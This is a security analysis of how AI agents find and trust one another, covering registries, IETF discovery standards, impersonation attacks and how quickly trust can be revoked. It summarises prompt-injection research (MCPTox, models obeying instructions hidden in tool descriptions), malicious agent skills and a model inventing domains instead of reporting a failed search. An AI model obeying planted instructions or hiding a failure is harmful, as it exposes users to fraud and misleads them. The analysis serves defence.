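In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose the NANDA Index for a future with trillions of agents, some of which move to a new address every few seconds. They think DNS updates too slowly for this. The index would hold only information that rarely changes, in records of at most 120 bytes. A billion records would take up at most 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

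A record contains little besides the agent's ID and the address of a file called AgentFacts. The supplier could keep this file on its own domain and update it without changing the index. To look up the invoicing agent, the purchasing agent gets the record, fetches the file and checks its signature. An issuer such as a company, a consortium or a certification body signs the file to vouch for its claims. The file also gives the invoicing agent's current network address, which the purchasing agent may cache for between 30 seconds and six hours, depending on how often the address changes.

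The manufacturer may not want the supplier to know that it is asking, so a second address in the record can point to a copy of the file that someone else holds.

Raskar and colleagues describe the index as a "quilt" of registries under different owners. A company with its own agent store could list an agent directly, under a name such as @company:shop. It could instead register only @company, and the index would send every client to the company's store. The company would then decide which agents the client sees and in what order. This may persuade large platforms to join, since they give up no control, but it limits how much the index can promote openness.

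The paper concedes that such small records make rich search difficult. A client without a name to look up needs a store or a separate search service, and whoever runs it ranks the results. Clients also accept claims only from issuers on an approved list, so whoever draws up that list decides whose skills count as verified.

The paper mainly presents a design. The design is meant to make address changes take effect worldwide in under a second, but the paper's own summary lists that goal as only partly specified.

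| Design | Where the description is | What the index holds | Who ranks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | On the publisher's domain | Whatever each search service chooses to index | Each search service |
| AGNTCY directory | On participating organisations' servers | Skills, and the location of matching records | Whoever builds a client or search page |
| NANDA Index | On the publisher's domain or with a third party | Names, and the location of signed facts | Agent stores and separate search services |

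### The July 2026 debate at the IETF

The IETF held a two-hour session in Vienna on 21 July 2026 on whether to set up a discovery working group called DAWN. The organisers had broad aims, and the main use in the introductory slides, IETF's *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, was for an agent to find another agent with specific capabilities. Many participants doubted this was feasible, according to the published minutes (IETF, 2026).

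An agent that asked who on the internet can translate French into English would probably get thousands of names and no basis for choosing among them. Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of TLS, argued that discovery across the internet is not plausible and is a totally different problem from discovery inside an organisation. Before debating whether to use DNS, Rescorla wanted to know whether people with existing systems wanted to make them work together. If nobody did, the IETF might have no reason to act. Rescorla also had little enthusiasm for an easier project, complaining that the group would solve the part that fits DNS and had no plan for anything difficult.

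Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the designers of the main protocol for internet calls, called global discovery unsolvable. He wanted the group to exclude it and deal with one kind of resource inside one organisation. He said discovery is manageable inside a company because the company's boundary largely defines whom to trust. Many companies already use directory protocols such as LDAP to look up staff and equipment, and a directory of agents would look much the same.

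Jari Arkko, a former chair of the IETF, worried that the group was looking for something simple just to get a charter approved. Existing protocols can handle some simple cases, while many people need help with complex ones. Arkko proposed leaving out strangers on the internet and covering one realistic case, in which a client discovers something from a party it already knows and trusts. This would need a way to start the request, a directory server with a record to return, and a data format.

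Web search engines routinely find strangers' pages, so "unsolvable" is too strong if it means that nobody can search the whole internet. The argument works better against a standard for search. Search engines compete by ranking pages differently, and they keep changing their methods to defeat spam. A standard method would be slow to change, and spammers could read it. Toerless Eckert argued at the meeting that no discovery protocol can answer complicated questions, so somebody should collect the data in a large database and let people query it through an AI system. The useful standard would then be a common format for the data. ARD divides the work in much the same way, but it also standardises how clients send their queries.

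#### The argument for including trust

Other participants objected that the plan left out trust. Muhammad Usama Sardar argued that leaving it out made little sense, because some of the agents a client finds across the internet will be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted the group to define trust before defining discovery, and to consider how agents behave after a client finds them. Naveed Ihsanullah, who designed DNSid, asked only that the group list the identity and accountability features its protocol would rely on, and decide who would provide them, before starting work on the protocol.

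Sardar's objection is strongest against internet-wide discovery, and much weaker if the client deals only with partners it already trusts. It still applies there, because an attacker may have broken into a partner's directory, or the directory may list agents that belong to somebody else. Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the session, agreed that choosing a suitable trust model would be difficult, but insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could finish its work. Ihsanullah's request would have fitted a narrow scope, because the group could write down what it needed from others without building it.

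### What the charter includes

The IETF's steering group first had to agree on what "narrow" meant. In August the draft charter covered discovery "between organizations" but not indexing across the wider internet. According to the IETF's voting record, steering group member Roman Danyliw blocked the charter and asked how the two differed. He also noticed that the charter only required the working group to "consider" protecting the integrity of the information, and asked whether the group could ignore the matter.

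The version the IETF approved on 22 October deals with both complaints. It limits discovery between organisations to cooperating parties with a trust relationship, and requires the group to protect the integrity of what those parties exchange.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Discovery on a local network, such as all the agents in a shop | Indexing and search across the wider internet |
| Discovery inside an organisation, such as all the agents an employee may use | Ranking resources, or matching them to what a user wants |
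| Discovery between partners, such as all of a company's agents for its customers | Identity management for agents, tools and skills |
| Basic public information: type, address, protocol and services | Full catalogues of capabilities |
| Integrity of the information exchanged | Other ways of managing or evaluating trust |

The manufacturer could use the resulting standard to find its supplier's invoicing agent but not to find a new cardboard supplier. The group will consider building on DNS, as DNS-AID does, and on mDNS, which devices such as printers use to announce themselves on a local network.

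The August draft, which the IETF had put out for comment, ruled out finding "discovery servers", meaning the directories themselves. The approved October charter is usefully broader because it allows a client to look for a catalogue that will help it continue the search. A manufacturer's agent might therefore use the IETF's protocol to find a supplier's catalogue and then read it in ARD's format.

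Progress will probably be slow. Under the August timetable, the group would submit its protocol to the steering group in December 2027 and its description of the overall architecture in January 2028. In July, Vyncke hoped to have the group ready for the IETF's next meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. The charter was approved in time, but no minutes or decisions from a DAWN session there seem to be available yet.

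### What others will have to provide

Other IETF groups are already working on part of what the charter leaves out. Charles Eckel, another member of the steering group, supported the exclusions because they keep discovery separate from identity and permissions. In the IETF's voting record, Eckel points to the WIMSE group, which in August was adopting a draft on how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. When one party acts on behalf of another, the draft relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account.

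Other projects are also working on identity, including ANS at the Linux Foundation. Groundmark, the project of former Tucows chief executive Elliot Noss, would use identity services to confirm who operates an agent. According to Domain Brief, each service would have to disclose how it checks this. The manufacturer could then refuse a confirmation based only on an email address, if its agent could interpret the disclosure.

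Companies will decide how to rank resources and which unfamiliar ones to trust. A search service can set rules for admission, and a manufacturer can set rules for what its agent may do with the results. The manufacturer might let its agent ask any listed company for a price but require an employee to approve a new supplier before the first payment. The charter gives the IETF no mandate to write common rules for such decisions, but it doesn't prevent companies from agreeing on them.

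The case for waiting to standardize open search is that engineers will know more once people have used these systems. At the Vienna meeting, Ted Hardie advised the IETF to find out which proprietary formats succeed and then make them work together. In the meantime, though, a search service may become dominant and lose interest in cooperating with its rivals. ARD's common interface reduces that risk if the large services keep supporting it, but Google and Microsoft can change their own products without asking anyone.

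## Which arrangement better resists impersonation

A fraudster can try to impersonate the supplier whether the supplier publishes on its own domain, joins a registry, certifies its agent's name or relies on search services. The fraudster has four main options.

- **Look-alike name.** The fraudster registers a name that resembles the supplier's, such as supplier-billing.example.
- **Name invented by a model.** The manufacturer's own language model makes up an address for the supplier, and the fraudster has registered it.
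- **Stolen right to publish.** The fraudster takes over supplier.example itself, or the supplier's account at a registry.
- **False description.** A publisher uses its own name, but its description is untrue or hides instructions for the client's model.

### Look-alike names

Suppose a forged invoice gives supplier-billing.example as the place to pay, and the manufacturer's purchasing agent looks it up. The domain's DNS records, TLS certificate and signed Agent Card all pass their checks, because the fraudster controls the domain. The manufacturer needs to know whether the domain belongs to its supplier, which domain validation doesn't check.

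If the agent has the contract, it can compare the two names character by character, a task that people are bad at but software does perfectly.

The comparison is less useful when a company has several domains. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, give google2.com as a name that looks fraudulent but belongs to Google. Self-publication handles this well because the supplier can use its old domain to announce a new one. If the purchasing agent comes across supplier-pay.example, it can check supplier.example for a record or catalogue entry that points to the new domain. It should refuse to pay if it finds none.

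A registry has no contract with the supplier to consult, so its reviewers, or a model working for them, would have to judge who owns supplier-billing.example. Mashood and Nabeel tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on this kind of question. They chose 36 brands that phishers often imitate and collected up to 50 domains that each brand owned and up to 50 that it didn't. Without tools, the models answered "no" to almost everything and rejected between 74% and 92% of the brands' real domains. The models did far better when they could look up who had registered a domain. With registration records and web search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 1,203 of 1,498 real domains and wrongly accepted only one of the 1,795 domains that the brands didn't own.

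That result is probably inflated, because Mashood and Nabeel had used the same kind of registration records to decide which domains the brands owned, so the models could look up many of the correct answers. The organisation name in such a record is also usually whatever the applicant typed, so a fraudster who typed the supplier's name might pass. A small supplier that keeps its details private might fail. Still, a registry that ran this check on new entries would catch some impostors that pass domain validation.

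ANS and ARD don't require such a check. Both tie an agent to a domain without asking whether the domain resembles somebody else's.

### The failure of Extended Validation

If a domain name doesn't identify a company, a certificate could give the company's legal name. Certificate authorities and browser makers tried this with Extended Validation (EV) certificates. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes how an applicant paid extra and went through days or weeks of checks that tied its domain to a legal entity. Browsers then displayed the entity's name beside the web address. One aim was to combat phishing, since a fraudster could copy a bank's website but wasn't supposed to be able to get a certificate in the bank's name.

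In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how to get an extended validation (EV) certificate in a famous company's name without breaking any rules. The payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, but each American state keeps its own register of companies, so Carroll could set up another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and apply for a certificate. Willison (2017) gives the cost as $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. The process took less than an hour of Carroll's time, according to a passage quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address, so visitors couldn't see that they were on the wrong domain.

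The certificate authority, Comodo CA, had followed the rules. Helme points out in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that legal company names don't have to be unique worldwide and that Carroll did control the domain. Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018 anyway, then apologised. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* explains that an employee had treated the certificate as impersonation, although Carroll hadn't tried to deceive anyone with it. By April another authority had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. Hardeman (2018) wrote on a Mozilla mailing list that EV had a serious problem because this was technically not an error.

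Most people also ignored the names. Thompson and colleagues at Google hid them from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks in January 2019 and compared these users with another 1% who could still see the names. Each group contained millions of users. Hiding the name had no significant effect on most of the behaviour they measured, which included submitting forms and using saved card details. Some names were also confusing. The budgeting site mint.com, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc."

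Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar on 10 September 2019, and Mozilla scheduled the same change to Firefox for 22 October, according to PKI Consortium's *Say goodbye to online brand protection* (2019), which objected to both decisions. The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Chrome, said the display didn't protect users as intended. In *Intent to Ship*, its notice of the Firefox change, Mozilla added that researchers had demonstrated the problem of identical company names 18 months earlier and that it knew of no fix since then.

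Agents would avoid the users' mistake because the manufacturer can program its agent to check the certificate every time and refuse payment unless it contains the right company name. The agent can also check the company's place of incorporation and registration number, which few people ever looked at. An EV certificate includes both, and they distinguish the Kentucky company from the Delaware one.

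However, a manufacturer that knows its supplier's registration number almost certainly also knows the supplier's domain. The certificate would be most useful when the supplier moves to a new domain. It is much less useful for judging an unfamiliar supplier, because it proves only that a company exists, and anyone can set one up for about $100. Courtney and colleagues also note that agents' addresses rarely have EV certificates, so a manufacturer that insisted on one would have few suppliers to choose from.

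### Names that a model makes up

An agent without a contract or address book may rely on its model's memory, and models sometimes produce names that have never existed. If a fraudster registers such a name, victims arrive without being sent a forged invoice. Most research on this problem concerns software packages, because a program can easily check a package name against a registry's list.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the install commands in the code and by asking each model which packages were needed. They counted a name as invented if it wasn't listed on PyPI or npm, the main registries for the two languages. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

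Attackers benefit most from invented names that a model repeats. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model, so an attacker usually had to know which model the victims used.

#### Repeats in 2026

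In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper's latest version, from November, corrects earlier mistakes and reports that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names were invented, about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did no worse than the others. But 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registered just one of those names could reach users of every model. Churilov did not test the stronger models released since.

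Weaker models still make many more mistakes. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Giving the models relevant reference material before they answered cut this to 11.5%.

So far, few attackers seem to have exploited the package names that models invent. Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages was malware, which npm removed. Churilov had also accidentally left the list of names shared by all five models online, but only one of the current 104 was registered during that time, as an empty package. The groups were too small to rule out that publishing the list had a moderate effect. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted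 malware in the past, which is more worrying.

A package registry can prevent some of these attacks by blocking the registration of certain names, and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names for this purpose. Churilov's original report to PyPI contained more than a hundred Python names, and PyPI's security team said outsiders could register only 41 of them. Blocking invented domain names is much harder because hundreds of registries sell them and there are too many plausible variations for a company to buy them all.

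#### Invented web addresses

In 2025 the anti-phishing company Netcraft asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or had no active content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. These figures don't support Netcraft's claim that more than one in three users could end up on the wrong site, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however many times the models gave it. A rare mistake therefore counted as much as a frequent correct answer.

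Nobody seems to have repeated Netcraft's test on 2026 models. The closest test is in another part of Mashood and Nabeel's study, where they asked their four models to list 50 domains for each brand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 82% of its domains belonging to the right brand, compared with 54% for the newer Sonnet 4.6. This task was harder than Netcraft's because it pushed the models to keep listing domains after they had run out of ones they knew. The models did badly on companies with few domains, such as the network provider Fastly.

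Web search sometimes made the answers worse. For most brands, Gemini 2.5 Flash's search tool timed out, and the model made up plausible domains instead of reporting the failure, so its accuracy fell to 5%. A purchasing agent therefore needs a firm rule to stop when a lookup fails.

*Phantom Squatting*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looks for signs that criminals are already using invented domains. Unit 42 put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small models from 2025. Of the 2.1 million web addresses the models produced, 37% didn't work. The questions were designed to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users would see fewer such addresses. Unit 42 says it found about 250,000 unregistered domains, which contradicts its statement that only about 87,630 of the addresses were on such domains.

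Unit 42's individual cases are more informative. On 8 March 2026 its models produced a domain name that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered it on 31 March and put up a phishing site. Unit 42 believes that the models and the attacker arrived at the name in the same way, but the attacker may have thought of it independently. Fraudsters were adding words such as "login" and "business" to brand names long before language models existed. In another case, a criminal had registered the domain 11 months before the models came up with it.

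#### What happens when an agent looks up an invented name

If the supplier publishes on its own domain and the purchasing agent looks up an invented one, the lookup normally fails harmlessly. But a fraudster who registers the invented domain can get a valid certificate and publish a signed Agent Card like anyone else. A registry that lets anyone publish has the same weakness. ANS would add an obstacle, because the name would not appear in its log until the fraudster registered it there too.

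A reviewed registry offers better protection if the agent uses nothing outside it, because most invented names will not be listed. Search services such as those in ARD also help because they return entries that exist, though those entries may be fraudulent. For existing suppliers, the manufacturer can avoid the problem entirely by having its model choose "the packaging supplier" from a list and having ordinary software fill in the address from the company's records.

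### Stolen rights to publish

If a fraudster takes over supplier.example, comparing the domain name with the one in the contract no longer helps, because they match. The fraudster can edit the DNS records, obtain a certificate and replace the Agent Card.

The simplest way to take over a domain is to buy it after its owner lets it lapse. In May 2022 an attacker bought the lapsed domain that a maintainer of ctx, a Python package, had used for email. The attacker used the email address to reset the maintainer's PyPI password, then uploaded a version of the package that stole credentials, all without breaking into PyPI itself. In June 2025 PyPI began checking for expired domains, and by August it had withdrawn the verified status of more than 1,800 email addresses.

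Registries that accept control of a domain as proof of identity have the same weakness. Someone who takes over supplier.example can put a new key in its DNS records and publish in the MCP Registry under the supplier's name, even if the registry's check works as designed.

A stranger can also take over a domain that hasn't expired. In November 2024 Infoblox, which employs two of the engineers behind DNS-AID, reported finding about 800,000 domains with a common fault in their DNS settings that allowed this. An attacker could take control through the company that hosted the domain's DNS, without breaking into the owner's account. Criminals had already hijacked about 70,000 of these domains. The owners often didn't know anything was wrong, which is a serious problem for a design that makes each publisher responsible for its own DNS.

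Losing a domain usually harms one publisher and its customers, but it can put others at risk too. In 2024 the security company watchTowr paid $20 for a lapsed domain that the registry for .mobi had once used to provide information about domain owners. More than 135,000 systems were still sending queries there, and some certificate authorities used the replies to decide who could approve a certificate. By sending false replies, watchTowr could have obtained certificates for other people's .mobi domains.

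#### Break-ins at registries

Smithery lists MCP servers and runs many of them for their publishers. In June 2025 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian discovered that a publisher could make Smithery's system read files outside the publisher's own project. One file contained a credential that gave access to more than 3,000 servers. An attacker could have changed what those servers did and collected the keys and passwords that customers sent through them. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

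A break-in at the MCP Registry would be less damaging, because the registry doesn't run servers or store their code. But an intruder could change the addresses in thousands of entries, and marketplaces that update every hour would soon copy the changes. Agents that get a supplier's address from the supplier's own domain would not be affected.

Attackers can also target publishers' accounts. In September 2025, an attacker used a look-alike of npm's domain to trick a developer into revealing login details, then added malicious code to 18 popular packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Only one person had been compromised, but the registry distributed the malicious code to everyone who updated while it was available.

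#### Detecting a new owner

The best protection is a key that the thief doesn't have and that the purchasing agent either saved earlier or can check against the contract. The supplier then needs a safe way to replace a lost key, or it could lock itself out.

The April draft of ANS describes three ways to detect a change of control. The registration authority repeats its domain check whenever a registration is renewed or a new version appears. A monitor checks public records for a new domain owner. The authority also checks whether a new operator is trying to register an agent under a name already in use. A thief who controls the domain will pass the repeated domain check, so the other two methods matter more.

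The draft by Courtney and colleagues requires the authority to revoke a domain's earlier registration when a new operator takes over. That is right if the supplier has sold its domain, but if a thief has hijacked it, the authority would cancel the supplier's registration and could then approve the thief's. The public log would at least show that the operator had changed, and a cautious client could stop paying until an employee had telephoned the supplier.

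### Genuine publishers with false descriptions

Some publishers can offer something harmful under their own names, without stealing a name or a domain. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. The package, which had about 1,500 downloads a week, secretly sent a copy of every message to an address its author controlled. The author had copied the software from Postmark, which had no connection with the package.

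The familiar name helped the package attract users, but how its author introduced the harmful code matters more for registries. The first 15 versions worked as described, and the copying began in the 16th. A reviewer who approved the package on its first day would have found nothing wrong. Checking every version could have caught the change, because the code was public. If the author had run the software on a private server instead, reviewers would have had no new package to inspect.

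Netcraft describes a similar fraud that did not centre on a registry listing. Criminals published a fake programming interface for the cryptocurrency network Solana on their own domains, so it would have passed all of the domain checks. They promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code projects, apparently so that AI coding assistants would recommend it. At least five developers copied the code into their own projects, where it could redirect payments to the criminals.

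#### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, hosts add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task. In February 2026 Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined were malicious, and it linked 335 of them to a single campaign. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading programs, but their setup instructions led users to install software that stole passwords. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check the skills.

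A larger study in the same month, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills from two registries were malicious, or 0.16%, compared with Koi's 12%. Koi had looked at one registry during a large attack, while the later study counted only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers could verify. One attacker who imitated well-known brands was responsible for more than half of the 157. Both studies suggest that a registry could remove much of the problem by catching a few prolific publishers.

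#### How well scanners work

Automated scanners find many but not all harmful entries. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, from January 2026, tested a scanner that looked for both malicious code and careless mistakes. The scanner found 82.5% of the faulty skills, and 86.7% of its alerts were correct. Scanners for MCP servers may be less accurate, since 56% of the alerts in Kraishan's sample were correct.

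Malicious entries are rare, so even a good scanner creates a lot of work. Suppose 160 of a registry's 100,000 skills are malicious. A scanner that finds 82.5% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 132 malicious skills and miss 28. It would also flag almost 1,000 harmless ones. Somebody would have to read all the alerts or risk removing honest publishers.

#### Instructions hidden in descriptions

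The 2025 study *MCPTox* tested how often 20 models obey instructions that researchers had planted in the descriptions of tools from 45 real MCP servers. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable and carried out the planted instructions in 72.8% of the tests, and the models hardly ever refused. These models are now old, so the figures don't show how often current ones would be fooled.

A signature doesn't help against this attack, because the publisher who wrote the hidden instructions can also sign them. The manufacturer can limit the damage by restricting what its agent may do after reading a description. For example, it could require an employee's approval before the agent pays into a new bank account. That rule would also help if somebody broke into the supplier's real agent and changed the account number.

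### Comparing the arrangements

| Attack | Own domain | Open registry | Reviewed registry | ANS or DNSid | Federated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | Works unless the client already knows the right name | Works unless someone complains | Reviewers may notice | Works, but a public log makes it easier to find | Depends on the search service |
| Name invented by a model | Fails until someone registers the domain | Fails until someone registers the name, which the registry can block | Usually fails | Fails until someone registers the name | Less likely, because results come from an index |
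| Stolen right to publish | Usually harms one publisher | A stolen account harms one publisher, a break-in may harm all | Same as an open registry | Saved keys and logs can expose it | A stolen domain passes the checks, but a false index can't speak for a domain |
| False description | No outside check | Little or no checking | Catches some, but may miss later changes | Identifies the publisher but doesn't check its claims | Search services may filter results |

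A registry's review works best against crude malicious listings. It can also reduce look-alikes, and it makes invented names much less useful to an attacker, as long as agents don't look outside the registry. But a registry that checks only who controls a domain offers little more protection than the domain alone, and the MCP Registry checks little more than that.

Registries concentrate the risk of stolen publishing rights. A large registry can afford better security than most small suppliers, so an entry may be safer there than on a neglected domain. But Smithery's flaw put more than 3,000 servers at risk at once, and even a supplier whose own systems were fully secure could not have prevented it. The danger is greatest when the registry also runs the servers or when agents ask it for an address before every payment.

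The manufacturer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by splitting the tasks as Mozley and colleagues suggest. It would use a reviewed registry to find new suppliers, and each supplier's own domain, plus a saved key, for payments.

No naming scheme can stop someone from publishing a false description under a genuine name. The manufacturer could use ANS to learn which domain was behind postmark-mcp or the false Solana interface, and DNSid to learn which domain's owner was supposed to be accountable for them. Neither would have revealed that the software was stealing emails or money. Somebody has to inspect what the software does, and inspect it again after each change.

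## Which arrangement can withdraw trust faster

When an inspection uncovers fraud, clients have to stop trusting the publisher before their next payment. How soon they stop depends on who can revoke trust, whether that party wants to, and how many old copies are still in use.

### Who can revoke

Five parties can act against the agent at supplier-billing.example, and each controls something different.

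| Who acts | What stops working | What the fraudster can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Its own records, files and keys | Everything, because the publisher is the fraudster |
| A registry | The listing | Serve clients that saved the address |
| A certificate authority | The certificate, for clients that check | Get a certificate from another authority |
| The domain's registrar or registry | The name and everything under it | Register another name |
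| The client | Its own agents' dealings with that name | Defraud other companies |

Self-publication lets the publisher withdraw trust fastest. If a thief steals the key of a supplier's invoicing agent, the supplier has every reason to do so. A malicious publisher won't withdraw trust in its own agent, so somebody else has to step in.

Certificate authorities are not well suited to withdrawing trust from a fraudster. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, anyone can report a problem with a certificate, and the authority must send its preliminary findings within 24 hours. It must revoke the certificate within 24 hours if it has evidence that the private key has leaked, and within five days if it has evidence of misuse. Only one of the listed reasons for revocation mentions misleading names, and it covers only wildcard certificates, which are valid for every name directly under a domain. If the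 fraudster has an ordinary certificate, the manufacturer would have to argue that it had been misused. The rules also suggest giving a police report of illegal activity more weight than a customer's complaint about missing goods. Even if the manufacturer succeeds, the fraudster still controls the domain and can apply to another authority the same day.

Suspending the domain does more damage because it removes the DNS records, the Agent Card's address and the means of renewing the certificate all at once. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars of generic domains such as .com to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of phishing, but they set no deadline in hours. National domains have their own rules.

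The manufacturer can block supplier-billing.example on its own systems within minutes and without anyone's permission. It can also let its agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, and withdraw trust from a supplier by deleting one line. Both measures protect only the manufacturer.

### Adding up the delays

A simple formula gives the longest time for which a client remains exposed:

```
exposure = time to detect
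         + time to decide
         + refresh interval of copy 1
         + refresh interval of copy 2 + ...
```

Refresh intervals add up when one copy feeds the next. Suppose a marketplace copies the official MCP Registry every hour, and the manufacturer's directory copies the marketplace once a day. After the registry deletes an entry, the marketplace can keep it for up to an hour. If the directory copies the marketplace just before the marketplace drops the entry, the directory keeps it for another day, up to 25 hours in all. Two marketplaces that each copy the registry directly don't add to each other's delay, because a client waits only for the copies between itself and the source.

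In the examples below, the supplier takes 48 hours to notice that an intruder controls its invoicing agent, and whoever must act takes another 24 hours to decide. Both figures are invented, as are the intervals marked "assumed".

| What the client relies on | Refresh intervals | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A DNS record | 1 hour, as in the ANS draft's example | 73 hours |
| A saved Agent Card | 24 hours (assumed) | 96 hours |
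| A registry entry, copied by a marketplace and then by the manufacturer's directory | 1 hour, as the MCP project suggests, plus 24 hours (assumed) | 97 hours |
| A certificate that the client never rechecks | None before expiry, up to 200 days | 4,800 hours |

If the agent also saved its directory's answers for a day, the third figure would rise to 121 hours. The fourth figure doesn't depend on how quickly anyone detects the theft or decides what to do, because news of the revocation never reaches the client. A thief who steals the key on the day the authority issues the certificate can use it until the certificate expires.

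These are worst cases. If a withdrawal comes at a random moment, the average wait for a single copy is half its refresh interval.

In the first three examples, people account for most of the delay. Cutting the DNS interval from an hour to five minutes would save 55 minutes out of 73 hours, while halving the time to detect the intruder would save a day. Detection can take much longer than two days. Cloudflare took a year and a half to learn about the certificates that Fina had wrongly issued for Cloudflare's DNS service. For most companies, an alert whenever a supplier's bank details change is probably more useful than a shorter DNS interval.

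### Revoking through DNS

Every DNS record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it. The examples in the drafts range from 60 seconds in Verisign's to 3,600 in DNS-AID and ANS. A resolver that gets an answer from another resolver's cache normally also gets the time remaining, so a chain of resolvers counts as one copy in the formula. But a client that saves the answer in its own files and ignores the TTL adds further delay.

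*DANE-Anchored Identity for Network Clients, Devices, and Autonomous Agents* (Ranjbar, 2026) proposes publishing a fingerprint of an agent's key in a DNS record signed with DNSSEC. To revoke the key, its holder deletes or replaces the record, and clients stop accepting the key when their cached copies expire. The record's TTL would therefore be the main limit on how long revocation takes. With a short TTL, revocation takes seconds or minutes, and clients need no certificate authority or revocation list. The proposal is a version 00 draft dated 21 July 2026, and Ranjbar works at Whisper Security.

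The holder has to choose a short TTL in advance. If resolvers have already cached the record with a TTL of one day, lowering the TTL in an emergency won't make them drop it sooner. With short TTLs, the domain's DNS servers also have to answer more queries.

A network attacker may be able to delay the revocation further. Deleting a record doesn't cancel the DNSSEC signature on old copies, which often remains valid for weeks. Someone who controls the client's connection could replay an old copy, and it would pass the check until the signature expired. Ranjbar doesn't discuss this attack. A publisher can limit it by using signatures that last only a few days, but then a short failure in its signing system could make the whole domain unreachable for clients that check signatures.

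CircleID's *IETF 127* reports that participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed Optimistic DNS, a proposal to save time by letting an application use an answer past its TTL while the resolver fetches a new one. When a browser loads a web page this way, the worst outcome is usually a failed connection and a second try. An agent about to pay an invoice should wait for the new answer, because it could otherwise send the money to an address that the supplier had already withdrawn.

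Ranjbar intends the design for operators that control and sign their own domains, not for the many websites without DNSSEC. The design also leaves the withdrawal of trust to the key holder, who may be the fraudster. But a hosting company that runs the domain for its customers can delete a malicious customer's record just as quickly.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Clients have had two ways to learn that an authority has revoked a certificate. One is a certificate revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The CA/Browser Forum requires authorities to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. The other way is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a client ask about a single certificate. An OCSP answer can remain valid for up to ten days, so a client that saved one just before the revocation could rely on it for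 that long.

The industry is moving away from OCSP. Each query reveals to the authority which site a user is visiting, and a page that draws on many domains can cause dozens of queries. Many clients also connect anyway if they get no answer, so an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the query. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025.

The case against OCSP is weaker for a purchasing agent than for a person browsing the web, because the agent can wait a second before paying and refuse to pay if it gets no answer. If an authority no longer offers OCSP, the agent can download the revocation list instead. But somebody has to program the agent to check, because the Forum only recommends that clients check for revocation, and many common programming libraries don't by default.

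Browser makers and certificate authorities have chosen to rely more on expiry, which every client already checks. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a schedule for shortening certificates' lifetimes. Apple proposed it, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. Among certificate authorities, 25 voted for it and five abstained.

The ballot also limits how long an authority may reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain. This matters when the supplier sells supplier.example, because an authority could rely on an old check to issue the supplier a new certificate after the sale. The sum of the two limits is the longest time a former owner could hold a valid certificate after last proving control.

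| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The buyer can shorten these periods by reporting the old certificate, but only if they know it exists. The guidelines for Extended Validation certificates still gave both limits as 398 days in July, when a CA/Browser Forum (2026) ballot proposed removing that outdated text.

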